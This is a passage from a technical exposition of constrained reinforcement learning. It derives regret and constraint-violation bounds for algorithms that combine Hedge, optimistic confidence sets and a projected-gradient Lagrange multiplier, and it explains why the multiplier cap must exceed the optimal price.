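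The *localised eluder dimension* counts only surprises at scales between $\varepsilon$ and a chosen limit $\sigma$, whereas the usual dimension allows every scale above $\varepsilon$. It also sums expected excess losses instead of squared residuals. When $\sigma$ is small enough, only functions that are already close to the truth on past data matter. The logistic curve is then nearly straight over the relevant range, and the dimension falls back to about $m$ times a logarithm. The analysis counts larger surprises separately, in a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For logistic models without states, the factor $e^S$ appears in this term instead of multiplying the square root.

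The localisation happens only in the proof, so the agent doesn't need an initial exploration phase. This lets Bakhtiari and colleagues extend the result to problems with states, where an agent cannot simply go to the states it would like to test. The leading term of their regret bound is proportional to the square root of the best policy's expected cost. Their theorem is about greedy policies and treats cost as the quantity to minimise, so using it for a budget would require redoing the analysis with the residuals of each policy's own backup.

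## How does Hedge choose policies while the price changes?

The bounds on estimation error hold however the agent picks its policies, so they do not ensure that it picks good ones. A delivery robot that always took the slow route would soon estimate that route almost perfectly and still collect too little reward. The agent therefore uses Hedge to choose policies based on the scores $\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda)$, and a gradient step to set the price.

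### Weights over policies

Hedge gives every policy in a finite class $\Pi$ a weight, which starts at 1. In episode $k$ the agent draws a policy $\pi^k$ with probability proportional to its weight and follows it to the end. It then multiplies each weight by the exponential of that policy's latest score:

$$p_k(\pi)=\frac{w_k(\pi)}{W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}w_k(\pi),\qquad w_{k+1}(\pi)=w_k(\pi)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)\big).$$

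Here $\lambda_k$ is the current price and $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. Write $\widehat L^k(p,\lambda)$ for the average score of a mixture $p$. With a suitable $\eta$, every policy $\pi$ in the class satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)-\widehat L^k(p_k,\lambda_k)\Big)\;\le\;H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}.$$

The proof follows the total weight $W_k$ and bounds it from both sides. In any one episode the estimated rewards span at most $H$ and the estimated costs, multiplied by the price, span at most $\Lambda H$. All scores therefore lie in an interval of length $R=H(1+\Lambda)$. Hoeffding's lemma, which also set the confidence threshold, then gives

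$$\frac{W_{k+1}}{W_k}=\sum_{\pi}p_k(\pi)\,e^{\eta\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)}\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(\eta\,\widehat L^k(p_k,\lambda_k)+\frac{\eta^2R^2}{8}\Big).$$

Multiplying over all episodes, and starting from $W_1=|\Pi|$, we get an upper bound on $W_{K+1}$. For the lower bound, note that the total weight is at least the weight of any single policy, which is $\exp(\eta\sum_k\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k))$. Taking logarithms of both bounds and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

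$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)-\widehat L^k(p_k,\lambda_k)\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\eta}+\frac{\eta R^2K}{8}.$$

The choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\log|\Pi|/(R^2K)}$ makes the two terms equal and proves the claim. Averaging over $\pi$ extends the claim to every fixed mixture, including the best one within the budget.

For a robot with $H=2$, a price cap of 2 and 1,000 policies, the bound over 10,000 trips is about 1,115, or 0.11 per trip. A million policies would raise it to about 1,577.

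The proof requires only that the scores lie in a bounded range and do not depend on the current draw. It therefore applies to the constrained problem, where the scores are not samples from any fixed distribution, because new data shrink the confidence sets and the price depends on the policies already played. The drawn policies' scores can also differ from their averages by chance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this adds at most $R\sqrt{K\log(1/\delta)/2}$ to the regret.

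Hedge needs a score for every policy in every episode, including policies the agent has never played. If the agent learned only the result of the policy it drew, its worst-case regret would grow with $\sqrt{|\Pi|}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|}$. For 1,000 policies, these factors are about 32 and 2.6. The agent avoids this larger regret by using the confidence sets to score every policy from the same records.

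### A price that follows the overruns

Let $g_k=\underline V^k_c(p_k)-b$ be the estimated overrun of the current mixture, where $\underline V^k_c(p_k)$ averages the lowest plausible costs of its policies. The agent starts with $\lambda_1=0$ and moves the price in proportion to the overrun, keeping it between 0 and the cap:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\big\{\Lambda,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha g_k\}\big\}.$$

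This is a projected gradient step. The slope of the Lagrangian in $\lambda$ is $-g_k$, so raising the price after an overrun moves downhill.

Compare the result with any fixed price $\lambda$ in the permitted range. Cutting $\lambda_k+\alpha g_k$ off at 0 or $\Lambda$ cannot take it further from $\lambda$, and $|g_k|\le H$, so

$$(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda)^2\;\le\;(\lambda_k-\lambda)^2+2\alpha g_k(\lambda_k-\lambda)+\alpha^2H^2.$$

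When we sum over episodes, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\lambda-\lambda_k)\,g_k\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2}{2\alpha}+\frac{\alpha H^2K}{2}\;\le\;\Lambda H\sqrt K\qquad\text{for }\alpha=\frac{\Lambda}{H\sqrt K}.$$

For $\lambda=0$, the first term vanishes and the bound halves. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022) use this update and proof in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*. Both step sizes depend on $K$. Ghosh et al. note that an agent that does not know $K$ can restart with doubled guesses and lose only a constant factor.

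### Three episodes by hand

In the earlier class of two policies, the scores under a budget of 0.5 are $1-0.5\lambda$ for A (reward and cost 1) and $0.5\lambda$ for B (reward and cost 0). We assume the agent already knows their rewards and costs, so only the weights and the price change. We use large steps, $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=2$, and a cap of 2 to make the changes visible.

| Episode | Price | Probability of A | Score of A | Score of B | Expected cost | Next price |
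|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

In the first episode the mixture spends exactly the budget, so the price stays at zero, but A's weight grows by a factor of $e$. The mixture then overspends and the price starts to rise. By episode 4 the price has passed its optimal value of 1 and B has the higher score, yet A still has a probability of 0.93 because of its accumulated weight. The price reaches the cap in episode 5, but A's probability first drops below one half in episode 8. After that the mixture underspends and the price falls.

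This overshooting is normal. The two bounds apply to sums over all episodes, so they do not guarantee that the latest price or mixture is close to optimal.

### Two learners in one game

We can read the procedure as a repeated zero-sum game. One player picks a mixture and wants the Lagrangian to be large, while the other picks a price and wants it to be small. Adding the two bounds shows that, for every fixed mixture $p$ and every price $\lambda$ in $[0,\Lambda]$,

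$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\widehat L^k(p,\lambda_k)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\widehat L^k(p_k,\lambda)\;\le\;H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}+\Lambda H\sqrt K.$$

Neither player could have gained much by switching to one fixed choice for the whole run. If the scores change only through the price, the average mixture and average price therefore form an approximate equilibrium. For A and B, the equilibrium is the fair coin and the price of 1 found earlier. Over 10,000 episodes, the right side is about 377, or less than 0.04 per episode.

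Because the two players are separate, either one's learning algorithm can be replaced without redoing the whole analysis. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) bounds the reward gap and the constraint violation of any method of this type by the regrets of its two learners plus the error in the value estimates, provided the price cap exceeds the optimal price. A learner with lower regret on either side therefore improves the final bounds.

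### Hedge over actions

Keeping a weight for every policy is impractical when $\Pi$ is large. The alternative is to run a small copy of Hedge in each state, with the actions as its options. The performance-difference lemma justifies this. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any reward signal,

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi'_h(a\mid s_h)-\pi_h(a\mid s_h)\big)\,Q^{\pi}_h(s_h,a)\Big].$$

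It follows from the previous section's telescoping identity, with $Q^\pi$ as the candidate and $\pi'$ as the policy the agent follows. The residual at step $h$ is then the expected difference at the next state between the values of acting by $\pi$ and by $\pi'$.

Now let $\pi'$ be the optimal policy $\pi^*$, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy $\pi^k$, and use the signal $r-\lambda_kc$. The expectation runs over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. The agent does not know how often $\pi^*$ visits each state, but these frequencies are the same in every episode, so it is enough for the agent to do well in each state separately. It updates

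$$\pi^{k+1}_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi^k_h(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\big(Q^{\pi^k}_{r,h}(s,a)-\lambda_kQ^{\pi^k}_{c,h}(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

Each copy of Hedge has regret at most $H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{K\log|\mathcal A|/2}$, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and adding up the $H$ steps gives

$$H^2(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\mathcal A|}{2}}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of states. With $S$ states there are $|\mathcal A|^{SH}$ deterministic policies, so $\log|\Pi|=SH\log|\mathcal A|$, and running Hedge with weights over whole policies would give a larger bound whenever $S$ exceeds $H$.

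Tan and colleagues point out that for softmax policies, the update is the same as the natural policy gradient, a standard method for improving a policy directly. Methods of this kind are called actor-critic methods, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of its Q-function.

When an estimated critic $f^k$ replaces the true Q-function, the regret has three parts. Hedge bounds the first. The second is minus the critic's Bellman residual along the path of $\pi^*$, which is at most zero if the critic is at least as large as its own Bellman backup. The third is the residual along the path of $\pi^k$, which the counting argument bounds. Bounding the second part this way requires optimism at every state and action that $\pi^*$ might reach, whereas using weights over policies requires it only at the starting state.

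### The growing set of policies

After $k$ updates, the actor's policy is a softmax of the sum of all past critics. It can therefore depend on $k$ functions from $\mathcal F$, so there are up to $|\mathcal F|^k$ possible policies. The confidence set must be valid for whichever one the agent reaches, so its threshold $\beta$ must include the logarithm of their number, $k\log|\mathcal F|$. For a class of a million functions and 10,000 updates, this term is about 138,000, compared with 14 for a single critic. The estimation error is of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$, so a threshold proportional to $K$ makes the bound linear in $K$ and therefore vacuous. The logarithmic term is slightly larger for a constrained agent, because each update adds a reward critic, a cost critic and a price.

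Tan and colleagues show that the growth depends on how often the critic changes, not on how often the actor does. They then analyse two algorithms for unconstrained problems.

DOUHUA (Double Optimistic Updates for Heavily Updating Actor-critics) recomputes an optimistic critic of the current policy in every episode and applies the Hedge update. Up to logarithmic factors its regret is

$$\sqrt{H^4K\log|\mathcal A|}+\sqrt{dH^4K\log|\mathcal F|},$$

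but only if the policy class does not grow. A sufficient condition is that the average of any number of functions in $\mathcal F$, each cut off at 0 and $H$, again belongs to $\mathcal F$. Tables satisfy it. Linear functions do not, because of the cut-off, and averaging two random forests of 500 trees produces a forest of 1,000.

Updating DOUHUA's critic rarely does not fix the problem, because the critic then evaluates a policy that the actor no longer uses. Its estimate is optimistic for the old policy but not for the new one, and the resulting error can grow in proportion to $K$.

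NORA (No-regret Optimistic Rare-switching Actor-critic) instead has its critic estimate $Q^*$, as GOLF does, so the actor's policy does not enter the backup. The confidence threshold then only has to account for $\log|\mathcal F|$ and the size of the class of backups. NORA replaces the critic only when the critic's excess loss on the data exceeds five times this threshold, which happens at most about $dH\log K$ times.

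There is a new error to control, since the backup assumes the critic's greedy policy while the agent plays the actor's. As long as the critic stays the same, Hedge moves the actor towards the greedy policy and bounds the gap. A new critic may favour quite different actions, and an actor with large weights on the old ones would need a long time to unlearn them. NORA therefore resets the actor to the uniform policy at every critic update. If there are $J$ resets, each costs about $H\log|\mathcal A|/\eta$, on top of a term of order $\eta H^3K$ for the whole run. The best learning rate gives a total of order $\sqrt{JH^4K\log|\mathcal A|}$, and with $J\approx dH\log K$ the regret is, again up to logarithms,

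$$\sqrt{dH^5K\log|\mathcal A|}+\sqrt{dH^4K\log|\mathcal F|}.$$

Resets thus multiply the first term by about $\sqrt{dH}$ and leave the growth in $K$ at the usual rate.

### What a moving price does to NORA

Tan and colleagues do not consider constraints, but we can infer from their proof where a price would cause problems. NORA needs a fixed target, and the optimal Q-function for $r-\lambda c$ changes with the price $\lambda$. If the agent estimates the reward and cost of its current policy separately, the targets no longer depend on the price, but they depend on the policy again, and the class grows again.

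A fine grid of prices makes the confidence sets valid for all prices and adds only a logarithmic term to the threshold, so validity is not the obstacle. The price update does not need a cost critic either. In the average-reward setting, Yu and colleagues fit one optimistic estimate for the combined signal and update the price from the cost observed in the episode.

The critic becomes outdated as the price changes. Suppose the agent refreshes it, and resets the actor, every $\ell$ episodes. The price moves by at most $\alpha H$ per episode, and using an outdated price adds at most $H$ times the difference between the old and current prices to an episode's regret, so the total added is at most $\alpha H^2\ell K/2$. The resets add an amount proportional to $K/\sqrt\ell$, and the price learner's regret contains $\Lambda^2/(2\alpha)$. With the usual $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt K$, the best refresh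 interval gives a total of order $K^{5/6}$. A slower-moving price, with $\alpha$ of order $K^{-3/4}$ and $\ell=\sqrt K$, reduces this to order $K^{3/4}$. This is a rough worst-case calculation, and a finer analysis might improve it, for instance if the price stabilizes. But the existing argument does not give a $\sqrt K$ bound when a price is simply added to NORA.

In linear models the policy class need not grow, because a sum of linear functions is linear. Cutting the critics off at 0 and $H$ would break this linearity, so the algorithms shrink uncertain features instead. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) lets the losses change arbitrarily between episodes, which rules out the usual argument for capping the price. Its algorithm limits the price by occasionally mixing a little of the uniform policy into the actor. Mixing breaks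 the simple softmax form, and after $n$ mixings the logarithm of the covering number is of order $n^2m^2$ for $m$ features. The algorithm therefore mixes only once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes, and the resulting bounds are of order $K^{3/4}$.

Five months later, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) removed the mixing and reached a $\sqrt K$ rate in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*. Their learning rate falls as past prices accumulate, and an extra term in the price update pulls the price down. They reset the actor, but not the price, whenever the data have become sufficiently more informative. When they count policies in the proof, they allow prices as high as $K^8$, because this cap enters the covering number only through its logarithm.

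For general function classes, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, combine Hedge over actions with a moving price. After each update they fit an actor with a fixed number of parameters to the policy that Hedge would have produced, then discard the old critics, which keeps the policy from growing. The fit has to reproduce only the differences between actions, because adding the same number to every action's score in a state leaves the softmax unchanged. Their guarantee is for the last policy, which they prove is nearly optimal and nearly within budget. Any fitting error stays in this guarantee however long the agent trains. With a perfect fit, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, far more than the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$.

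### Is Hedge needed?

The agent computes its scores from earlier episodes, so it knows $\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)$ for every policy before episode $k$ begins. It could simply play the policy with the highest score. This is the optimistic best response to the current price, and no fixed policy or mixture can beat it in any episode:

$$\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)-\widehat L^k(\pi^k,\lambda_k)\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

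The whole Hedge term disappears, including the 1,115 in the robot's bound, so Hedge is unnecessary for a fixed environment and a finite $\Pi$ with a confidence set for every policy. Efroni and colleagues analysed both kinds of algorithm in the tabular case, and the bound that Ghosh and colleagues list for the best-response version is smaller by a factor of $H$. The best-response agent mixes policies by alternating between them, as the agent that monitored two sites did. With A and B, it would play A until the price passed 1, then switch to B, and keep going back and forth.

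The agent needs Hedge when it learns the current scores only after it has acted, as happens when losses change arbitrarily between episodes. Suppose two policies earn 1 and 0 in turn, so that whichever did better in the last episode does worse in this one. Over $K$ episodes, an agent that always picks the last episode's better policy earns nothing, while either policy alone earns $K/2$ and Hedge comes within order $\sqrt K$ of that. Running Hedge over actions also lets the agent apply a formula in the states it visits instead of searching through all policies.

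Ghosh and colleagues had another reason to avoid the greedy choice. Their algorithm for linear MDPs works backwards from the last step, estimates separate Q-functions for reward and cost, and selects actions by the combined score $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. It uses the values at one step as regression targets for the step before, and computes those values from the same data it uses in the regression. The proof must therefore hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, which requires the set of these functions to have a small covering number.

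Greedy choices work well without a constraint, because changing a Q-function by $\varepsilon$ changes its maximum by at most $\varepsilon$. With a constraint, a tiny change in the combined score can switch the action, which makes the separate reward and cost values jump. The counterexample, restated in terms of costs, has a price of 1 and two actions. One action has reward value $M$ and cost value about $M-1$, and the other has reward value 1 and cost value 0. Their combined scores nearly tie, so an arbitrarily small error determines whether the reward value is $M$ or 1. Such ties are common at the optimal price, as the robot's two routes showed.

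Their remedy is to choose actions with a softmax,

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\kappa\,(Q_{r,h}(s,a)-\lambda_kQ_{c,h}(s,a))\big).$$

If the combined scores change by at most $\varepsilon$, the action probabilities change by a total of at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$. In return the agent loses up to $\log|\mathcal A|/\kappa$ per step compared with the greedy choice. A large $\kappa$ is affordable, because it enters the logarithm of the covering number only through a further logarithm. Ghosh and colleagues set

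$$\kappa=\frac{K\log|\mathcal A|}{2(1+\Lambda+H)},$$

which limits the loss over the whole run to $2H(1+\Lambda+H)$, however large $K$ is. With two actions, two steps, a cap of 2 and 10,000 episodes, $\kappa$ is about 693 and the total loss is at most 20. An action whose score is 0.01 higher is then 1,024 times as likely, so the policy is greedy in all but near-ties.

The formula resembles Hedge but uses only the current Q-functions, not the sum of all past ones. It is a smoothed best response, and its policy class does not grow with the number of episodes. Ghosh and colleagues also consider rounding the estimates to a fixed grid and then acting greedily, a technique from work on two-player Markov games. They prefer the softmax because rounding takes extra computation and may have no efficient implementation outside linear models. An agent that compares whole policies from a finite $\Pi$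 needs neither softmax nor rounding, because its confidence sets already hold for every policy it could choose.

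## How do the parts combine into two bounds?

The optimistic scores, the small estimation errors, Hedge and the changing Lagrange multiplier each have their own bound. Adding these bounds gives one inequality that limits both regret and violation. Zhan and colleagues use this argument for CMDPs with a general function class $\mathcal F$ to prove that the regret and weak violation of their algorithm, DORIS-C, are both of order $\sqrt K$.

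The algorithm below is DORIS-C, restated for costs instead of utilities, with two small changes. It updates the Lagrange multiplier using the estimated overrun of the whole mixture, whereas DORIS-C uses the estimate for the one policy the agent drew. It also uses a different step size for this update, which improves the violation bound. The benchmark is now the best mixture of policies in $\Pi$ instead of the best single policy. Zhan and colleagues have to assume strong duality for $\Pi$, but it always holds for mixtures over a finite class.

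### The algorithm

The designer supplies the classes $\mathcal F$, $\mathcal G$ and $\Pi$, the budget $b$, the number of episodes $K$, a failure probability $\delta$ and a margin $\xi$ by which some policy in $\Pi$ is known to stay under the budget.

1. Set the price cap to $\Lambda=2H/\xi$ and the confidence threshold to $\beta=\frac{H^2}{2}\log(2|\mathcal F||\Pi|KH/\delta)$. Set the learning rate of Hedge to $\eta=\sqrt{8\log|\Pi|/(H^2(1+\Lambda)^2K)}$ and the step size of the price to $\alpha=\Lambda/(H\sqrt K)$. Give every policy a weight of 1 and start the price at $\lambda_1=0$.
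2. Before episode $k$, build the confidence sets $\mathcal F^k_r(\pi)$ and $\mathcal F^k_c(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ from the records of episodes 1 to $k-1$.
3. Find the highest reward value $\overline V^k_r(\pi)$ and the lowest cost value $\underline V^k_c(\pi)$ in these sets, and compute the score $\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k)=\overline V^k_r(\pi)-\lambda_k(\underline V^k_c(\pi)-b)$.
4. Draw a policy $\pi^k$ with probability $p_k(\pi)$ proportional to its weight. Follow it to the end of the episode and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
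5. Multiply the weight of every policy by $\exp(\eta\,\widehat L^k(\pi,\lambda_k))$.
6. Compute the estimated overrun of the mixture, $g_k=\underline V^k_c(p_k)-b$. Set $\lambda_{k+1}$ to $\lambda_k+\alpha g_k$, cut off at 0 and $\Lambda$.
7. Return to step 2 until $K$ episodes are over.

The scores in step 3 depend only on earlier episodes, so the draw in step 4 cannot influence them. The record of episode $k$ first affects the scores in episode $k+1$.

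### One inequality for every price

Let $p^*$ be the best mixture within the budget, and let

$$U=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^k}_c-b\big)$$

be the total overrun. It has a sign: $U$ is negative if the agent leaves part of the budget unused, and the weak violation is its positive part $[U]_+$. The aim is to bound $\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\lambda U$ for every fixed price $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$ at once.

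The derivation starts from the score of $p^*$. The agent does not know this mixture, but optimism guarantees that its score is at least its true Lagrangian. Since $p^*$ respects the budget and the price is never negative,

$$\widehat L^k(p^*,\lambda_k)\;\ge\;V^{p^*}_r-\lambda_k\big(V^{p^*}_c-b\big)\;\ge\;V^{p^*}_r.$$

Hedge ensures that the total score of the agent's mixtures is not far below that of $p^*$. Writing out the score of $p_k$ as $\overline V^k_r(p_k)-\lambda_kg_k$ therefore gives

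$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{p^*}_r-\overline V^k_r(p_k)+\lambda_kg_k\Big)\;\le\;H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}.$$

The left side still contains the prices $\lambda_k$ that the algorithm happened to use. The bound on the price learner, $\sum_k(\lambda-\lambda_k)g_k\le\Lambda H\sqrt K$, replaces them. When we add it, the terms $\lambda_kg_k$ cancel and the fixed price takes their place:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{p^*}_r-\overline V^k_r(p_k)+\lambda g_k\Big)\;\le\;H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}+\Lambda H\sqrt K.$$

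This inequality involves the estimated values of mixtures, but regret and overrun depend on the true values of the policies that the agent drew. Two corrections account for this difference.

The first correction accounts for the randomness in drawing policies from the mixtures. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for sums of random differences, the gaps between the estimated rewards of the mixtures and those of the drawn policies add up to at most $H\sqrt{K\log(2/\delta)/2}$. The same bound holds for cost. Treating reward and cost separately makes the result valid for all values of $\lambda$ at once, so $\lambda$ does not have to be fixed before the run.

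The second correction is for estimation. Write

$$E_r=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\overline V^k_r(\pi^k)-V^{\pi^k}_r\big),\qquad E_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^k}_c-\underline V^k_c(\pi^k)\big)$$

for the total errors on the policies played. The argument with Bellman residuals bounds each by about $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$. Zhan and colleagues call the dimension $d$ in this bound the Bellman evaluation eluder dimension, because it counts the residuals of every candidate under every policy in $\Pi$.

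With both corrections, every $\lambda$ in $[0,\Lambda]$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\lambda U\;\le\;B(\lambda),$$

where

$$B(\lambda)=E_r+\lambda E_c+H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}+\Lambda H\sqrt K+(1+\lambda)H\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2}}.$$

The right side is largest at $\lambda=\Lambda$. Let $B=B(\Lambda)$. Up to further logarithms, it is of order

$$(1+\Lambda)\Big(H^2\sqrt{dK\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|)}+H\sqrt{K\log|\Pi|}\Big).$$

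The inequality can fail if a true Q-function falls outside its confidence set, if the residuals on past data are larger than expected, or if the draws are unlucky. Each of these events has probability at most $\delta$, so the inequality holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$.

### Regret

At $\lambda=0$ the overrun disappears and the price learner's bound halves, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\le\;E_r+H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}+\frac{\Lambda H\sqrt K}{2}+H\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2}}.$$

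The cost error $E_c$ has dropped out, since an agent that underestimates a cost is too willing to pay it, and this doesn't reduce its reward. The reward error $E_r$ remains, but without the factor $1+\Lambda$. Only the learning terms grow with the cap, because a high price widens the range of scores that Hedge has to cope with. For $\Lambda=2H/\xi$ the regret is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{dK\log\frac{|\mathcal F||\Pi|KH}{\delta}}+\frac{H^2}{\xi}\sqrt{K\log|\Pi|}.$$

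This agrees with the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, who combine the two terms into one with the factor $H^2+H^2/\xi$. Their regret bound also contains only the dimension for reward.

Efroni and colleagues found the same structure in the tabular case. With one constraint, the regret bound for their best-response algorithm is an estimation term that does not depend on the Lagrange multiplier, plus $\rho H\sqrt K$. Here $\rho$ is the optimal reward minus the Slater policy's reward, divided by the margin by which that policy satisfies the constraint.

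### Why violation needs strong duality

The obvious next step is to set $\lambda=\Lambda$ and solve for $U$, which gives $U\le(B-\mathrm{Regret}(K))/\Lambda$. If regret were never negative, the proof would be finished. But an agent that overspends can earn more than $p^*$, and the only limit on its advantage so far is the trivial one, $\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ge-HK$. Inserting this gives

$$U\;\le\;\frac{B}{\Lambda}+\frac{HK}{\Lambda}.$$

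With $\Lambda=2H/\xi$, the second term is $\xi K/2$, so the bound allows an average constraint violation of half the margin per episode, however long the agent learns. Letting the cap $\Lambda$ grow with $K$ would shrink this term but raise the bound on regret.

The delivery robot shows what is missing. The table gives $\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\lambda U$ over 1,000 trips for three fixed ways of behaving.

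| Behaviour | Regret | Total overrun | Sum at $\lambda=0$ | Sum at $\lambda=1$ | Sum at $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route every time | −200 | 200 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| Slow route every time | 200 | −200 | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| A fair coin before each trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small bound at $\lambda=0$ rules out always taking the slow route, and a small bound at $\lambda=2$ rules out always taking the fast route. A small bound at $\lambda=1$ rules out neither, because 1 is the robot's optimal multiplier, at which the extra reward from the fast route exactly offsets the penalty for the extra near-collisions. If $\lambda$ were capped at 1, a robot that always took the fast route would satisfy the inequality for every permitted $\lambda$ even with $B=0$, yet its violation would still grow in proportion to the number of trips. The cap must therefore be strictly above the optimal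 multiplier.

Strong duality turns this into a proof, because it limits the gain in reward to $\lambda^*$ for each unit of overrun. Summed over the episodes, this gives a much better lower bound on regret than $-HK$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\ge\;-\lambda^*U.$$

Now suppose that $U$ is positive, since otherwise the weak violation is zero. The combined inequality at $\lambda=\Lambda$ then yields

$$B\;\ge\;\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\Lambda U\;\ge\;(\Lambda-\lambda^*)\,U,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Violation}_{\text{weak}}(K)\;\le\;\frac{B}{\Lambda-\lambda^*}.$$

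Slater's condition gives $\lambda^*\le H/\xi$. If the cap is $2H/\xi$, the denominator is at least $H/\xi$, so the violation is at most $B\xi/H$.

The same two inequalities also limit how negative regret can become. If $U$ is positive, regret is at least $-\lambda^*B/(\Lambda-\lambda^*)$, which is at least $-B$ because $\lambda^*$ is no larger than $\Lambda-\lambda^*$. If $U$ is zero or negative, regret cannot be negative. When the optimal price is positive, the agent also cannot leave much of the budget unused, because its regret is at least $\lambda^*$ times the unused amount. For the robot, whose optimal price is 1, the unused allowance of near-collisions is at most the regret.

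The lower bound on regret has no extra terms because every episode starts afresh and the sums use expected values. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* studies an agent that acts in one unbroken run of $T$ steps, and the corresponding inequality has two further terms, one of order $\sqrt T$ and one constant. Both are proportional to the span (the largest difference between the values of two states) of the optimal value function for the multiplier $\lambda^*$. They account for randomness during the run and for the possibility that it ends in a worse state than the one it started in. They grow no faster in $T$ than the errors already in the upper bound, so dividing by $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ still bounds the constraint violation.

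### Choosing the cap

Capping the dual variable at twice the bound $H/\xi$ on its optimal value is a compromise between the violation and regret bounds. If the cap is $cH/\xi$, the division multiplies the cost error $E_c$ in the violation bound by at most $c/(c-1)$, which is 11 for $c=1.1$, 2 for $c=2$ and 4/3 for $c=4$. But the learning terms in the regret bound grow roughly in proportion to $c$. A cap barely above $H/\xi$ makes the violation guarantee nearly useless, and raising $c$ beyond about 4 improves that guarantee only slightly.

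*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* also says that earlier algorithms cap the Lagrange multiplier because they need a strict upper bound on its optimal value. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses the cap $2H/\xi$ in a setting where the agent must also learn its features. Its bounds on regret and violation both grow like $K^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt K$, and the paper attributes this slower rate entirely to errors in the learned features.

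The bound $\rho$ is sharper than $H/\xi$ because it takes the reward of the Slater policy into account, but using it can weaken the violation bound. Efroni and colleagues put no upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier but scale its steps by $\rho$. Their violation bound contains the factor $1+1/\rho$, which becomes large if the Slater policy earns almost as much as the optimum, even though such a policy makes the problem easier. This happens because the reward error $E_r$ is also part of $B$, and dividing it by a small $\rho$ magnifies it. An agent that badly overestimates rewards may violate the constraint in pursuit of them, and a small multiplier does little to stop it. Using $H/\xi$ avoids the problem because the margin $\xi$ can never exceed $H$, so the divisor is at least 1.

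The choice of cap on the multiplier matters even more for a guarantee about the last policy. Tran and colleagues add a small penalty of strength $\tau$ to the Lagrangian, which keeps the multiplier from oscillating. If the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*_\tau$ for the penalised problem lies strictly inside the permitted range, the derivative of the penalised Lagrangian with respect to the multiplier is zero there, so the constraint violation at the optimum is exactly $\tau\lambda^*_\tau$. A cap of $2H(1+\log|\mathcal A|)/\xi$ ensures this for every $\tau$ up to 1. Making $\tau$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ is then enough to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$.

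An earlier analysis by Müller and colleagues had error terms proportional to $1/\Lambda$ and to $\tau\Lambda$. Keeping both below $\varepsilon$ requires a cap $\Lambda$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ and a penalty $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$, which slows learning. Tran and colleagues attribute the improvement in their tabular episode count, from order $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$, mainly to their fixed cap.

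### How the margin enters each bound

A smaller margin forces a higher cap, and one might expect both bounds to suffer. The regret bound does. Its learning terms are proportional to $1+\Lambda$, so they grow like $1/\xi$. In the violation bound, however, the division by $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ removes the factor again:

$$\frac{\xi}{H}B=2E_c+\frac{\xi}{H}E_r+(2H+\xi)\left(\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2}}\right)+2H\sqrt K.$$

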